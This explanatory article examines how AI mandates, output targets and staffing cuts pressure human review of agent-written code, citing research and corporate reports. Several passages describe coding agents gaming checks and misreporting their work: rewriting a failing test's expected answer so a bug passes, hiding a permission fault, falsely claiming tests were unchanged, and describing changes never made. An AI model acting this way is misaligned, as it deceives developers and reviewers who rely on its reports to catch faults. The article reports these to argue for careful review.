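# How AI mandates, output targets and staffing cuts discourage review of AI-generated code

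## Code review of agent-written changes and what puts it under pressure

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the product. The formal version dates from 1976, when Michael Fagan described code inspections at IBM. These had stages for planning, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, and could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026). The version in general use today is lighter. The reviewer opens the change in a web tool, reads it when time allows, and comments on particular lines.

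For most of that history, people wrote the code they submitted. Now much of it comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit code, run commands and tests, and report what they did. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent runs a language model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running the tests, other software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats until the model treats the task as complete. The paper cites a count by Robbes and colleagues, who found traces of agent use in 22 to 29 percent of 128,018 active projects on the code-hosting site GitHub by February 2026. Agents write code faster than people can review it, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a study of one large multinational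 software company, calls the result a bottleneck.

### From a request to a merged change

In an invented example, an online shop has a discount code that takes ten percent off until May 31. Customers notice that it still works in June, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The shop's program already includes a test for this case, a few lines that run the pricing function on known inputs and check the result against the correct price. A $100 item bought on June 2 with the expired code should cost $100, but the function returns 90, so the test fails.

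The agent edits the pricing function and runs the test, which fails again. It then edits the test, which now passes. The agent ends with an agent success report, its own statement that the task is done: "Fixed the expired-code bug. All tests pass."

A developer who reads only those two sentences will believe that the shop now refuses expired codes, and that the test which exposed the bug has confirmed the repair. The second sentence is even true. But anyone who opens the changed test file finds this, with a minus sign on the old line and a plus sign on the new one:

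```
- assert price(100, code="SPRING10", date="June 2") == 100
+ assert price(100, code="SPRING10", date="June 2") == 90
```

The expired discount code still takes ten percent off, and the test now passes only if it does. A colleague who later fixed the function properly would see the test fail and might think the fix was wrong.

The developer who ran the agent has the first chance to catch this, in the author check, which is the developer's inspection of the agent's work before submitting it. This can be a careful reading of every changed line or a glance at the success report. The developer then opens a pull request (some companies call it a diff), which is a proposed code change sent to others for approval. The agent often writes its description. The author or a routing tool picks one or more reviewers. Human review is inspection by a person other than the author. Many companies add automated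 review, in which an AI system, instead of a person, comments on the change or approves it. The author answers the comments and revises the code, and the reviewers accept or reject the result. If they accept it, the merge puts the change into the shared code. Everyone who works on the shop's program then builds on the merged change, including its weakened test.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that in public GitHub projects, the developer who ran the agent was the only person to examine 40.1 percent of agent-written pull requests. In comparison, 21.5 percent of human-written pull requests had no reader other than their author.

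### When the success report and the code disagree

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes an edit very similar to the one in the shop. A permission check gave an unknown user role administrator rights when it should have denied that role everything. A correct test caught the fault, but the agent could not edit the faulty file, so it rewrote the test to require that an unknown role be allowed to delete things, and the test passed. The agent's closing message did mention the bug, so a developer who read it carefully would have had a warning.

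The researchers had set this up with ten earlier sessions in which the test really was out of date and updating it was the right repair. The agent carried its own notes from those sessions into the new one. Agents built on five different models hid the permission fault in 33 of 60 runs with such notes and in none of 15 runs without them. Across all the faults in the experiment, 79 percent of the edits that hid a fault kept the test's inputs and changed only the expected answer, as in the shop. No agent deleted a test or a check in these runs, so an automatic alarm for missing tests would not have gone off.

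A success report can also be false about the tests. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a senior engineer quietly loosened a failing check so that it accepted either of two answers, and labelled the change "answers cleanup". The agent had to tell the person in charge of the release about the state of the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 noticed the looser check but still wrote, "Neither the tests nor solution.py were changed." Claude Fable 5.1 opened the log of changes, found the edit and reported it.

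The same researchers ran a small follow-up on the difference between reading a report and reading a change. Models took over work in which an earlier model had cheated. When the new model received only the files and the earlier messages, an edited test survived in 17 of 18 runs. When it also received the list of changed lines, the edited test survived in 1 of 18. The list helped much less where the earlier model had left the test alone and added a special case to the program to satisfy it. That code survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22 without the list. These readers were AI systems, so the results are better evidence about automated review than about human review. Still, a changed expected value is easy to spot when the old and new lines are side by side, and very hard to spot in the new file alone.

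All of these set-ups are designed to provoke the fault. It appears to be much rarer in ordinary work, though nobody has a good count. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) covers 504 steps of work by coding agents and records no case in which the agent's version passed while the project's original tests failed. Milanese and colleagues looked at 114,134 merged pull requests in 391 Java projects. Of the existing tests that agent-supported pull requests modified, 0.79 percent lost every explicit check, compared with 0.49 percent of those that human-authored pull requests modified. The losses clustered in a few projects, and some may be harmless reorganization, so they conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. Their measure would also miss the shop's test, because that test still contains a check, although it checks the wrong thing.

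*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' descriptions of their changes with the changes themselves. It classed 1.7 percent of 23,247 pull requests as clearly mismatched. Among the partial and full mismatches sorted by hand, the most common kind (45 percent) was a description of changes the agent had not made. Maintainers accepted only 28 percent of the clearly mismatched pull requests, against 80 percent of the rest, which suggests that many maintainers noticed something wrong. The 1.7 percent is probably too low, because the scoring formula found only a little over half of the real mismatches in a hand-labeled sample. The formula relies on rough signs, such as whether a pull request that mentions tests touches any test files, and would likely have scored the shop's pull request as consistent.

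Passing tests can mislead even when the agent hasn't altered them. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a case in Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task was to fix an explicit "flush" command, which should push waiting text to the screen at once. One small model made every ordinary write trigger a flush and left the command itself doing nothing. The test passed because it checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. In the experiments in *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them with a throwaway demo, while the software library the user had requested was unused or did not exist.

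An agent's report that it fixed a bug is sometimes an honest mistake, based on a check that passed. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested an agent on a database rigged so that a fault came back about once per second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a trial write succeeded in the short gap before the fault returned. Passing tests don't necessarily mean the bug is fixed, and a person has to look at the code and the tests together to know how much the tests leave unchecked.

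### What review is for

*Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025) cites a Microsoft survey in which 165 managers and 873 programmers ranked finding defects as the top reason for code review. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) lists other benefits from the research literature, including spreading knowledge, keeping team members aware of each other's work, recording why decisions were made, and sharing ownership of the code.

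In the shop, a reviewer who reads the two changed lines catches the fault. They also learn how the shop calculates discounts, so a second person can repair the pricing function when the first is on vacation. One senior developer told Newman and colleagues that review is "my main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product." A colleague who approves the change also shares responsibility if it fails. An AI reviewer provides little, if any, of this shared responsibility. Newman and colleagues cite work by Alami and colleagues, who found that AI review tools weaken the collective accountability of peer review, partly because nobody owes the tool a careful reading in return.

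Review serves the first purpose less well than its reputation suggests. Bacchelli and Bird found that style corrections, small improvements and questions about intent dominate reviewers' comments, and Czerwonka and colleagues concluded that reviews at Microsoft mostly fail to catch deep faults in a program's logic. *The End of Code Review* draws on these findings to argue that coding agents supersede human inspection. The findings deserve weight, and they do mean that skipping some reviews does less harm than people might assume. But they come from a time when the author had written the code and could usually explain it. If the developer who ran the agent has read only the success report, the reviewer is the first person to read the code. The findings on deep faults also provide little evidence about how often a reviewer would catch a changed expected value in a test, which is visible to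 anyone who opens the file.

### Why review is easy to squeeze

The burden of review is immediate and visible to everyone. The median developer in the survey by Newman and colleagues spends six to ten hours a week on it, roughly a full working day. During those hours, the author waits for an answer and the reviewer makes no progress on their own task. One interviewee keeps hearing developers ask, "When do I do my own work?" Review also requires attention, which runs out, and a large change scattered over many files uses more of it than a small one.

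The benefit of careful review comes later and mostly goes to other people. If the reviewer catches the weakened test, the shop loses no money in June, but no record shows that someone prevented a loss. When a reviewer approves the change without reading it, the loss builds up over weeks until the finance team discovers it. Customer support answers the complaints, and another developer spends an afternoon finding out why a passing test protects a bug. Careful reading would also have spread knowledge of the code, but nobody in particular benefits from that knowledge until somebody needs it. A team can therefore go faster this month by cutting review time and see only the gain, even before a manager sets a target that gives reviewers no credit for checking.

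Three management decisions put pressure on code review. An AI-use mandate, which is a rule or stated expectation that employees use AI tools, with or without a penalty, can increase the amount of agent-written code to review. A throughput metric counts output per person or team over a period, such as merged changes per engineer per month, so it rewards merging code rather than reviewing it first. Staffing cuts leave fewer people to review the code and may remove those who knew what it was supposed to do.

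### Three grades of evidence

Each of these pressures is easier to describe convincingly than to prove. The evidence comes in three grades, which support different conclusions.

A documented policy is a memo, a performance-review form or a public statement by an executive that sets out a rule or a target. It establishes what the company asked for, but not that anyone reviewed less as a result.

Employees who worked under a policy can give more direct evidence of how it had its effect. One developer told Newman and colleagues of a need "to merge 3 PRs a week" (pull requests), and interviewees thought that such numbers may weigh more in performance reviews. Another complained that people "don't look at the code they're producing." Such statements can be accurate but unrepresentative, since the researchers chose most of their interviewees for their heavy review loads. A survey shows how common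 a perception is, such as the perception of reviewing less thoroughly than one would like, but it still records only what people report about their work. Agarwal and colleagues excluded academic papers from their collection of blog posts and forum threads for this reason, to keep what practitioners believe separate from what researchers have measured.

Measured changes in review, taken from the review tool's own records of who opened a pull request, who commented and how long approval took, are the strongest and scarcest kind of evidence. They can contradict the view that review is declining. When Agarwal and colleagues traced public GitHub projects over time, the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 toward the steady rate for human-written ones, about 14 percent, by early 2026. Review of agent-written changes therefore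 became more common in those projects, although public projects cannot show what happened inside companies with mandates or targets. In the same data, whether agent-written pull requests get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether the developer who ran the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. An analyst who counts the author's own check as human review can therefore report healthy oversight of a change that no second person opened.

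## Company rules that require developers to use AI

An AI-use mandate can range from a sentence in a memo to a rule enforced by the threat of dismissal. Its effect on a developer depends on what the company counts, who sees the count, and whether the company uses it to decide pay, promotions and layoffs. Several large technology companies added AI use to their performance reviews between spring 2025 and early 2026. Meta withdrew its measures of AI use in September 2026.

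### From a stated expectation to dismissal

Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shop software company Shopify, sent staff a memo in late March 2025 and then published it to get ahead of a leak. In it, he called effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", including executives (Nolan, 2025, *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs*). The company added questions about AI use to its performance reviews and to the questionnaires colleagues use to assess each other. Lütke made no explicit threat, but he wrote that although staff were "welcome to try" to opt out, he couldn't see it working.

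The memo also requires teams to show why they can't get the work done with AI before they ask for more people. Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as “baseline expectation”* (2025) quotes Lütke's suggestion that teams imagine their area with autonomous agents already on the team. The rule has no exception for reviewers, so a team whose pull requests wait too long for review would have to explain why an AI reviewer couldn't shorten the queue before asking for another reviewer.

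Julia Liuson, who ran the Microsoft division that builds tools for programmers, wrote to managers in June 2025 that using AI was "no longer optional". According to HR Grapevine (2025), citing Business Insider, she wanted managers to include AI use in their "holistic reflections" on each person's performance. Davis (2025), in *‘No Longer Optional’*, adds that Microsoft was considering formal metrics. Until it adopted any, managers had to use their own judgment. A manager who knows the work can give a developer credit for spending a week fixing a bad change by hand, but a count of AI use would make it look as if the developer did very little that week.

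Coinbase, the largest US cryptocurrency exchange, fired engineers for not setting up AI coding tools. The company had bought licenses for two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, heard that it might take several quarters to get engineers to use them. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) recounts his response, which he described on a podcast that Fortune reported on in August 2025. He posted in the company's chat that every engineer had to start by the end of the week, and that he would hold a meeting on Saturday for those who hadn't. Some had a good reason, such as a trip. "Some of them didn't, and they got fired," Armstrong said. Engineers only had to set up the tools and did not yet need to use them every day. Armstrong also wanted AI to write half of the company's code by the end of the quarter, up from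 about a third, and this goal may matter more for review.

By early 2026, companies were tracking individual engineers' use of AI. Slashdot's *Tech Firms Aren't Just Encouraging Their Workers To Use AI* summarizes a February press report that Google had begun to factor AI use into some software engineers' reviews, and that Meta's new review system could track how many lines of code an engineer wrote with AI assistance. In a survey by the consulting firm Section, 42 percent of tech workers said in October 2025 that their direct manager expected them to use AI in daily work, up from 32 percent eight months earlier. eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, also from February 2026, reports that Google had not yet formally tied AI use to reviews, so the practice there was probably uneven.

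In November 2025, Janelle Gale, Meta's head of people, told employees that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that performance reviews would cover how employees used AI to deliver results and whether they built tools that made their teams more productive. Meta also tracked each team's AI adoption on dashboards and had a game called Level Up in which employees earned badges. According to eWeek, the results now influenced promotions and bonuses.

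Meta denies that it grades employees on how much they use AI. Its spokesperson Tracy Clayton told IT Brew, for *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI*, that the company bases reviews on the "impact generated by these tools." But an engineering manager at Meta told Gergely Orosz, for *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (2026), that managers consider token usage in calibration, when they compare their ratings. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so an agent that does more work uses more of them. The manager said token usage does not decide a rating alone, but that managers now see an engineer with both low perceived impact and low token usage as a blatant low performer.

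A company can rate developers on impact and still decide unclear cases by how much they use AI. Developers who spend much of their week reviewing colleagues' code may well be among those cases, because the faults they prevent leave no record.

In a July 2026 lawsuit, 26 Meta employees alleged that the company had used token-usage dashboards, among other data, to choose whom to lay off when it cut about 8,000 people. Their main complaint is that Meta disproportionately selected people who had taken medical, parental or family leave (Fortune, 2026). Meta said that the claims "lack merit", according to Fox Business' *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*. The court denied the employees' first request but could still grant a preliminary injunction after further evidence, according to the law firm Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*.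 The allegation about token usage remains unproven, but developers who believe it have a reason to keep their token counts high.

### Leaderboards and why companies dropped them

Employees started some of the competition over token counts themselves. One Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics, after Anthropic's model Claude, which listed the top 250 token users among more than 85,000 staff and gave out titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports total use of over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user averaged 281 billion, which could have cost more than $1.4 million at the price of one Claude model. Some employees ran agents for hours to raise their totals, which is known as "tokenmaxxing". The employee closed the leaderboard in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it, and Meta said it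 had not asked for the closure. A separate, official dashboard tracked software engineers' token use.

Meta executives had encouraged heavy use of AI. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. "Keep doing it," he said. "No limit." But in a memo that April, quoted by The Decoder, he wrote that nobody should use AI tools for their own sake and that "token usage alone is not a measure of impact of any kind".

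Amazon also set a usage target and had a leaderboard. It told employees that token use would not count in performance reviews, but several worried that managers watched it anyway, according to Fortune (2026). Amazon said it closed the leaderboard because it had met the goal of encouraging AI use, but employees told 404 Media they suspected the company closed it because it was easy to cheat and encouraged expensive waste. One said they had cheated after management told them they weren't using AI enough. Amazon's later guidelines state that usage is not the goal, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive*.

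Cost was a major reason other companies pulled back. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping employees' AI use by June 2026. *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (ABC News, 2026) describes workplaces where costs had risen without a similar rise in productivity.

Meta then changed its performance review guidance. On September 1, 2026, two executives, Maher Saba and Santosh Janardhan, told engineers that the company would not use adoption dashboards or token counts to assess their impact. Long Yue (龙玥) describes the new guidance in *Meta宣布调整AI绩效考核标准，“刷Token”行为被明确否定*, an article for a Chinese financial news site that relays The Information's report. The guidance drops instructions to use AI for particular tasks and asks managers to consider the quality of output, the speed of work, and the complexity and scope of the problems an engineer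 takes on. By then, agents assisted with 93 percent of code changes at Meta. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing*, some employees told Wired they were relieved, although Meta was also encouraging them to try a new agent that uses more tokens than ordinary coding tools.

The change removes one reason to generate code just to improve a metric, but it does not give developers more time to review code, and speed is still on the list.

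### How a usage rule can reduce checking

A company that requires developers to use agents can also require a careful human review of every pull request, so a usage mandate does not by itself forbid or shorten review. Lütke's memo lists "critic" and "tutor" among the roles AI can play, and a developer could increase their usage by asking an agent to explain unfamiliar code or look for faults in a colleague's change.

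One mandate at Meta even gives engineers a reason to read AI-generated code closely. The Information reported that Saba asked engineers to produce at least one code change a week to improve MetaCode, the company's in-house coding agent. Meta encourages them to fix the model's mistakes, which requires noticing them, and to submit the corrections as training data.

Most usage measures count generating code but not verifying it. In the online shop example, a developer uses no tokens by opening the changed test and seeing that it now expects the wrong price. If they restore the test and repair the pricing function by hand, they still use none, and the share of code written by AI ends up lower than if they had merged the agent's version unread. A goal such as Armstrong's, that AI should write half the code, therefore counts slightly against anyone who replaces an agent's work with their own. Sending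 the agent back to fix the fault would raise the developer's token count, but so would starting an unrelated task, which takes less effort than reading the code.

*At What Cost?* (2026), a paper on developers' well-being, argues that current productivity metrics rarely account for the mental load of managing AI-written code, and describes companies that raise their expectations while reducing headcount. Uber's figures show how easily managers can overlook the work of checking code. Orosz reports that Uber classes engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month as power users, and that they open 52 percent more pull requests than engineers who use AI less. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, treats the difference as a gain in productivity. The comparison does not measure the quality of the changes, and engineers who were already prolific may be the ones who use agents most.

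A rule to use agents first also causes trouble when it covers work that needs close understanding. Developers can check routine code quickly because they know what the result should look like, but checking intricate code can take longer than writing it. One participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026), a study of software professionals, had this experience with code that "looked correct but contained subtle hallucinations and inefficient queries". That developer could write the next such feature by hand if allowed to, but a rule that requires an agent forces them to choose between a long check and a quick look. If their manager has also shortened the deadline because AI is supposed to be faster, the quick look becomes hard to resist.

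Shopify's requirement to use AI in the prototype phase is less risky in this respect, because a team can throw a prototype away. The memo's call for "reflexive" use is broader. The consultancy Forrester praises much of the memo in *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* but advises companies to use AI judiciously rather than reflexively. According to eWeek, some Meta employees similarly worried that their company's policy would penalize people in specialized roles where the tools are less useful.

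An agent can also change more code than reviewers have time to read. Suppose it updates 200 files to a new way of handling errors, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each. Reviewing them all would take ten hours. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, that is the top of the range for the median developer's total review time in a week. If several teams do this at once, reviewers will have to sample the files, trust the tests, or approve code they have not read.

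In *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* (404 Media, May 2026), a designer at a midsized tech company said it was telling staff to use agents for broad changes across its code. "There's no way to evaluate whether that much code is well-written or secure," the designer said, especially with hundreds of programmers doing the same. The article also quotes a remark that the quality of the output matters less than "our willingness to participate". Developers also said they were losing their skills, which, if true, would make them worse at checking code as well as writing it.

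These accounts are anecdotal. 404 Media granted its sources anonymity because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or feared retribution, so readers cannot check their claims against the companies' records. The article also draws on complaints from online forums, where discontented developers may be more likely to post.

*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reported in October on an Adaptavist survey of 1,000 developers in five countries. Of these developers, 52 percent said they use AI more often than necessary to meet their organization's expectations. Some 47 percent said their employer judges them on how much they use AI rather than on the quality of their work, and 58 percent said AI use is becoming a formal performance metric. The survey also found that 37 percent worried they could lose their job if they didn't use AI.

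The 52 percent agreed only that they use AI more than they need to, which could include people who use it well most of the time. The article's opening goes further, suggesting that half of developers use AI "mainly" to show management that they are adopting it. Adaptavist also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells software services, including to companies that want to improve how their developers work. The published figures don't cover code review. The closest finding is that 85 percent consider time to solve problems properly, without constant deadlines, critical to a good working environment.

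### The productivity pressure paradox

Pressure to use AI can also undermine the productivity that managers want from it. In *Maybe We Need Some More Examples*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Software Engineering, Miller, Choudhuri and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 developers at one large software company, two from each of 27 teams. Each pair was matched on role, seniority and programming language, but one developer used GitHub Copilot often and the other seldom. Over about two months in spring 2025, the frequent users used it on a median of 33 days and the infrequent users on a median of 5.5. Because teammates shared a manager and a codebase, the researchers could ask the frequent user how to overcome the obstacles that had stopped the other.

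Many of the developers described the same cycle. Managers expected more output because the tools were available, and deadlines tightened. But developers needed time to learn which tasks suited the tool, how to break up a large request and what background to give it. When a deadline was close, they went back to the methods they knew. As a result, they never learned the skills that would have saved them time, and the higher expectations remained. One developer called this a "chicken or egg problem", and Miller and colleagues call it the productivity pressure paradox.

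Developers at other companies also report raised expectations. A participant in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), a survey of developers, described "a growing expectation to deliver more simply because these tools are available". A participant in *Technostress in the Age of AI* said that their bosses were "giving me more work to do in less time".

How the productivity paradox affects review depends on what developers do when they run out of time. Those interviewed often went back to writing code themselves, which leaves less agent-written code to check. A developer whose AI usage is counted may instead keep using the agent to keep their numbers up, without having learned where it tends to fail and therefore where to look for errors. Miller and colleagues did not test this, though they list critical evaluation of AI output among the skills that successful users developed.

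The evidence is limited because all the participants volunteered and worked at a company that promoted AI heavily. The researchers counted only Copilot use, so someone who preferred another tool could be counted as an infrequent user. They also state that interviews of this kind cannot establish cause. Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft, which owns the maker of Copilot, although the main finding is unflattering to companies that sell or require such tools. Agents have improved a great deal since spring 2025, and developers may now need less practice to get a good first result.

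### Management's case for a mandate

Managers who impose these rules argue that adoption lags without a push. Armstrong expected it to take several quarters otherwise. According to eWeek, Meta's internal surveys showed that a significant portion of its engineers did not use the available tools consistently, despite the company's heavy investment in AI. Companies that pay for licenses also want to know that they are getting value from them. Voluntary adoption may depend on temperament, with curious developers using agents every day and their teammates hardly using them, as in the pairs that Miller and colleagues studied.

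Lütke argues that skill comes with use. He called using AI well "an unobvious skill" and thought that many people give up when their first prompt doesn't produce the ideal result. The interviews support this. One infrequent user asked an agent to change about 15 files, got some errors and went back to working by hand. A teammate who had similar trouble at first learned to tell the tool what they wanted, what they had tried and where it had failed. On this view, a mandate gets people through the unrewarding early period, and it could even improve checking, since a developer with months of practice has seen many of the ways an agent goes wrong.

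Another argument for mandates is security. At the software maker Autodesk, some employees secretly used coding tools that the company had initially blocked. Roy Akerman of the security company Silverfort told IT Brew that he likes mandates because they steer employees toward approved tools. A company that knows which agents its developers use can more easily set rules for reviewing the code those agents write.

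The interviews also give some support for pushing developers to use AI. Clear messages from leadership gave developers confidence and permission to spend time learning, and one who had stalled decided to try again after a month of such messages. Another developer, whose leaders said little, reported that the team "haven't really done much with that". Encouragement, practical examples and set-aside time helped in these cases. Developers particularly valued watching a colleague use the tool for one of the team's usual tasks. Companies can provide this support without counting tokens in performance reviews. Armstrong's Saturday meeting offered no training in how to judge what an agent had written.

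The argument that companies must require AI use because developers are slow to adopt it also weakens as adoption rises. Agents assisted 93 percent of Meta's code changes, so the company had little left to gain from counting tokens.

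## Why a target for merged changes gives no credit for checking

A merged change adds one to the count whether the developer read every line of it or never opened it. Reading it also takes time that the developer could have used for the next change. Merged changes still look like a better measure than tokens, which a developer can use without producing anything, because somebody has at least accepted the code.

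### What companies count

The most common throughput metric is the number of merged changes, or pull requests, per engineer. Uber has used it for years. In the DX conference talk *Uber’s journey of measuring AI impact on developer productivity*, Abhishek Tibrewal of Uber says his team needed a consistent, reliable number, and that this one worked while people wrote the code because more activity roughly meant more value. Even then it left out a lot. In his example, a one-line fix for a crash that affects users in Brazil counts as one pull request, and so does a 2,000-line internal tool that nobody uses.

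Agents make the number of merged changes a worse measure of useful work, because a single task given to an agent can produce tens of pull requests. If a developer asks an agent to rename a method in 500 files, the count goes up even though the product stays the same. In early data from Uber, 70 percent of the tasks its in-house background agents carried out were upkeep, such as small fixes and clearing out old settings. *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* (Medisetty, 2026) reports that by August 2026, Uber attributed more than 70 percent of all its pull requests to agents. At such a company, a count of pull requests per engineer mostly measures what agents produced under that engineer's name.

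In *Shipping 100+ PRs to production in a week* (2026), an engineering leader at Imprint, a credit card company, reports merging 170 pull requests in seven days that November. Earlier stages of the effort had produced five to ten a week, then 20, then 40, and slow approvals were one of the obstacles. In a 40-hour week with no meetings, 170 changes leave 14 minutes for each, including the time to decide what to ask the agent for. Reading each change for an hour would take 170 hours, which is more than there are in a week. Many of the changes may have needed less than 14 minutes, and Imprint still has a person approve every configuration update that an agent proposes.

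Lines of code are an older measure with a worse reputation. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-generated code at one organization grew from roughly four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the yearly rate. The practitioner who gave these figures could not put a monetary value on the extra code: "I also don't know what the delta is worth." Counting lines can even penalize checking. Another practitioner in the study found a thousand lines that an agent had duplicated, as well as a function that nothing called. If a reviewer has the author delete such code, the product becomes easier to maintain, but the author's line count falls.

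Some companies also report the share of their code that AI wrote. This share measures adoption more than output, though it often appears on the same dashboard as output. The newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that AI wrote 65 to 72 percent of Uber's code in tools built into a code editor and, by definition, 100 percent in agents that run from the command line. In *The Code-Generation Percentage Your Org Shouldn't Be Measuring*, West (2026), who works with a team of agents every day, calls the percentage easy to compute and trivial to game, and points out that it does not show whether anyone will be able to explain the system in six months.

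There may be no good unit to replace merged changes. Shore (2026) argues in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed* that nothing a software team produces comes in a standard size, whether pull requests, features or bug fixes. Uber is trying to count features shipped instead, but Tibrewal concedes that his team has not yet clearly defined a feature.

### How a measurement at Uber became a judgment about engineers

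Uber found that engineers who use agents on at least 20 days a month open 52 percent more pull requests than their colleagues. This finding shows how a count can turn into a target without anyone deciding that it should. Orosz considers it useful as one piece of data, but Uber's chief executive, Khosrowshahi, treated it as a claim about the engineers themselves. On a podcast, he said heavy AI use was "changing their productivity in a way that I've never ever seen before", and imagined that in five years Uber might add agents instead of engineers.

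When AI tools still mostly suggested code for people to accept, Uber's analysts estimated what the heaviest users would have shipped without the tools and compared that with what they did ship. They attributed a 19 percent gain to the tools. Tibrewal says that simply comparing these users with everyone else would have greatly overstated the effect, partly because productive engineers tend to adopt new tools first. The 19 percent doesn't apply to the 52 percent, which comes from different tools and a different definition of a heavy user. But the earlier analysis suggests that some of the 52 percent, possibly a large part, is not due to AI.

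The 20-day threshold then became a goal itself. The share of engineers who met it rose from 7 to 61 percent in under six months. The analysts realized only afterwards that they were measuring how often people opened the tools, not how well they used them. Tibrewal says "we were stuck with it" because several teams had by then written the number into their goals.

Orosz thinks it fair to assume that large companies will look at pull requests per engineer when they choose whom to lay off. This is an inference, not a documented policy at Uber. But an engineer who finds it plausible has a reason to merge more pull requests, even if no manager has set a target. When Uber executive Andrew Macdonald was asked to connect the company's output figures to useful features for customers, he answered, "That link is not there yet", according to The Mainstream's *Uber says AI coding tools boosted productivity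 by 25%*.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities rely on it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart’s Law)* traces the sentence to her article *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities. Strathern noted in the article that the audits were less about students' education than about the provision institutions made for it.

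Merged changes used to be a passable sign of useful work because a developer usually had to understand a problem before changing the code. Once there is a target, a developer can raise the count without doing more useful work. They can split one change into three, which does no harm and may help the reviewer, because small changes are easier to read. They can pick easy tasks and leave the hard ones to somebody else. They can also spend less time checking, which is the hardest for a manager to notice because the records look the same whether or not anyone read the change.

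*An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzed 1,154 posts from Reddit and Hacker News and found frequent complaints from developers about measures that reward quantity, such as GitHub's public graph of each user's activity. The posts came from discussions that contained the phrase "AI slop", so few are by satisfied users of AI.

An economic model from 1991 explains why a developer under a target would cut checking in particular, and by how much. Goodhart's law is a warning rather than a theory, so it doesn't explain either.

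### The two-task model

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a worker with several tasks whose employer can measure only some of them. In one example, a schoolteacher whose pay depends on test scores has a reason to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and clear writing, which the tests don't measure. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who gave her students test answers in 1989 to improve her own rating. Her case is a fair analogy for the agent in the online shop that edited the test.

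In the simplest version for software, a developer spends *m* hours getting changes merged and *k* hours checking them. The company can count merged changes but cannot observe careful checking. It pays a fixed salary *b* plus a bonus of *a* for each hour's worth of merged changes. The developer chooses *m* and *k* to make this as large as possible:

*a* × *m* + *b* − *C*(*m* + *k*)

*C* is what the work costs the developer in effort and lost free time. It depends only on the total number of hours, so checking and merging compete for the same attention. Write *C′* for the cost of one more hour. The developer will divide their time between the two tasks only if one more hour of either brings in exactly what it costs:

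*a* = *C′*(*m* + *k*) for merging

0 = *C′*(*m* + *k*) for checking

Both lines can be true only if *a* is zero. With any bonus, an hour of merging earns the developer more than an hour of checking for the same effort, so the developer stops checking altogether.

With no bonus, the same developer may do a lot of checking. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will work up to some limit without extra pay, and may enjoy it. Someone on a fixed salary doesn't mind how the employer divides their time between tasks, and so will check if asked to. The paper proves that when the work is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, the best pay scheme of this simple kind is a fixed wage, even for a worker who doesn't mind financial risk.

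Code review is rarely that important, since most unread changes are still worth something. The paper has a more general formula for cases where the tasks compete less than perfectly. If the company can count merged changes without error, it reduces to:

*a* = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ is the value to the company of one more hour of merging, and *B*₂ is the value of one more hour of checking. The fraction, which comes from the developer's costs, is the number of hours of checking that one more hour of merging displaces. The best bonus is therefore the value of the merging minus the value of the checking it displaces. If an hour of each is worth the same and every extra hour of merging displaces half an hour of checking, the bonus should be half of what it would be if only merging mattered.

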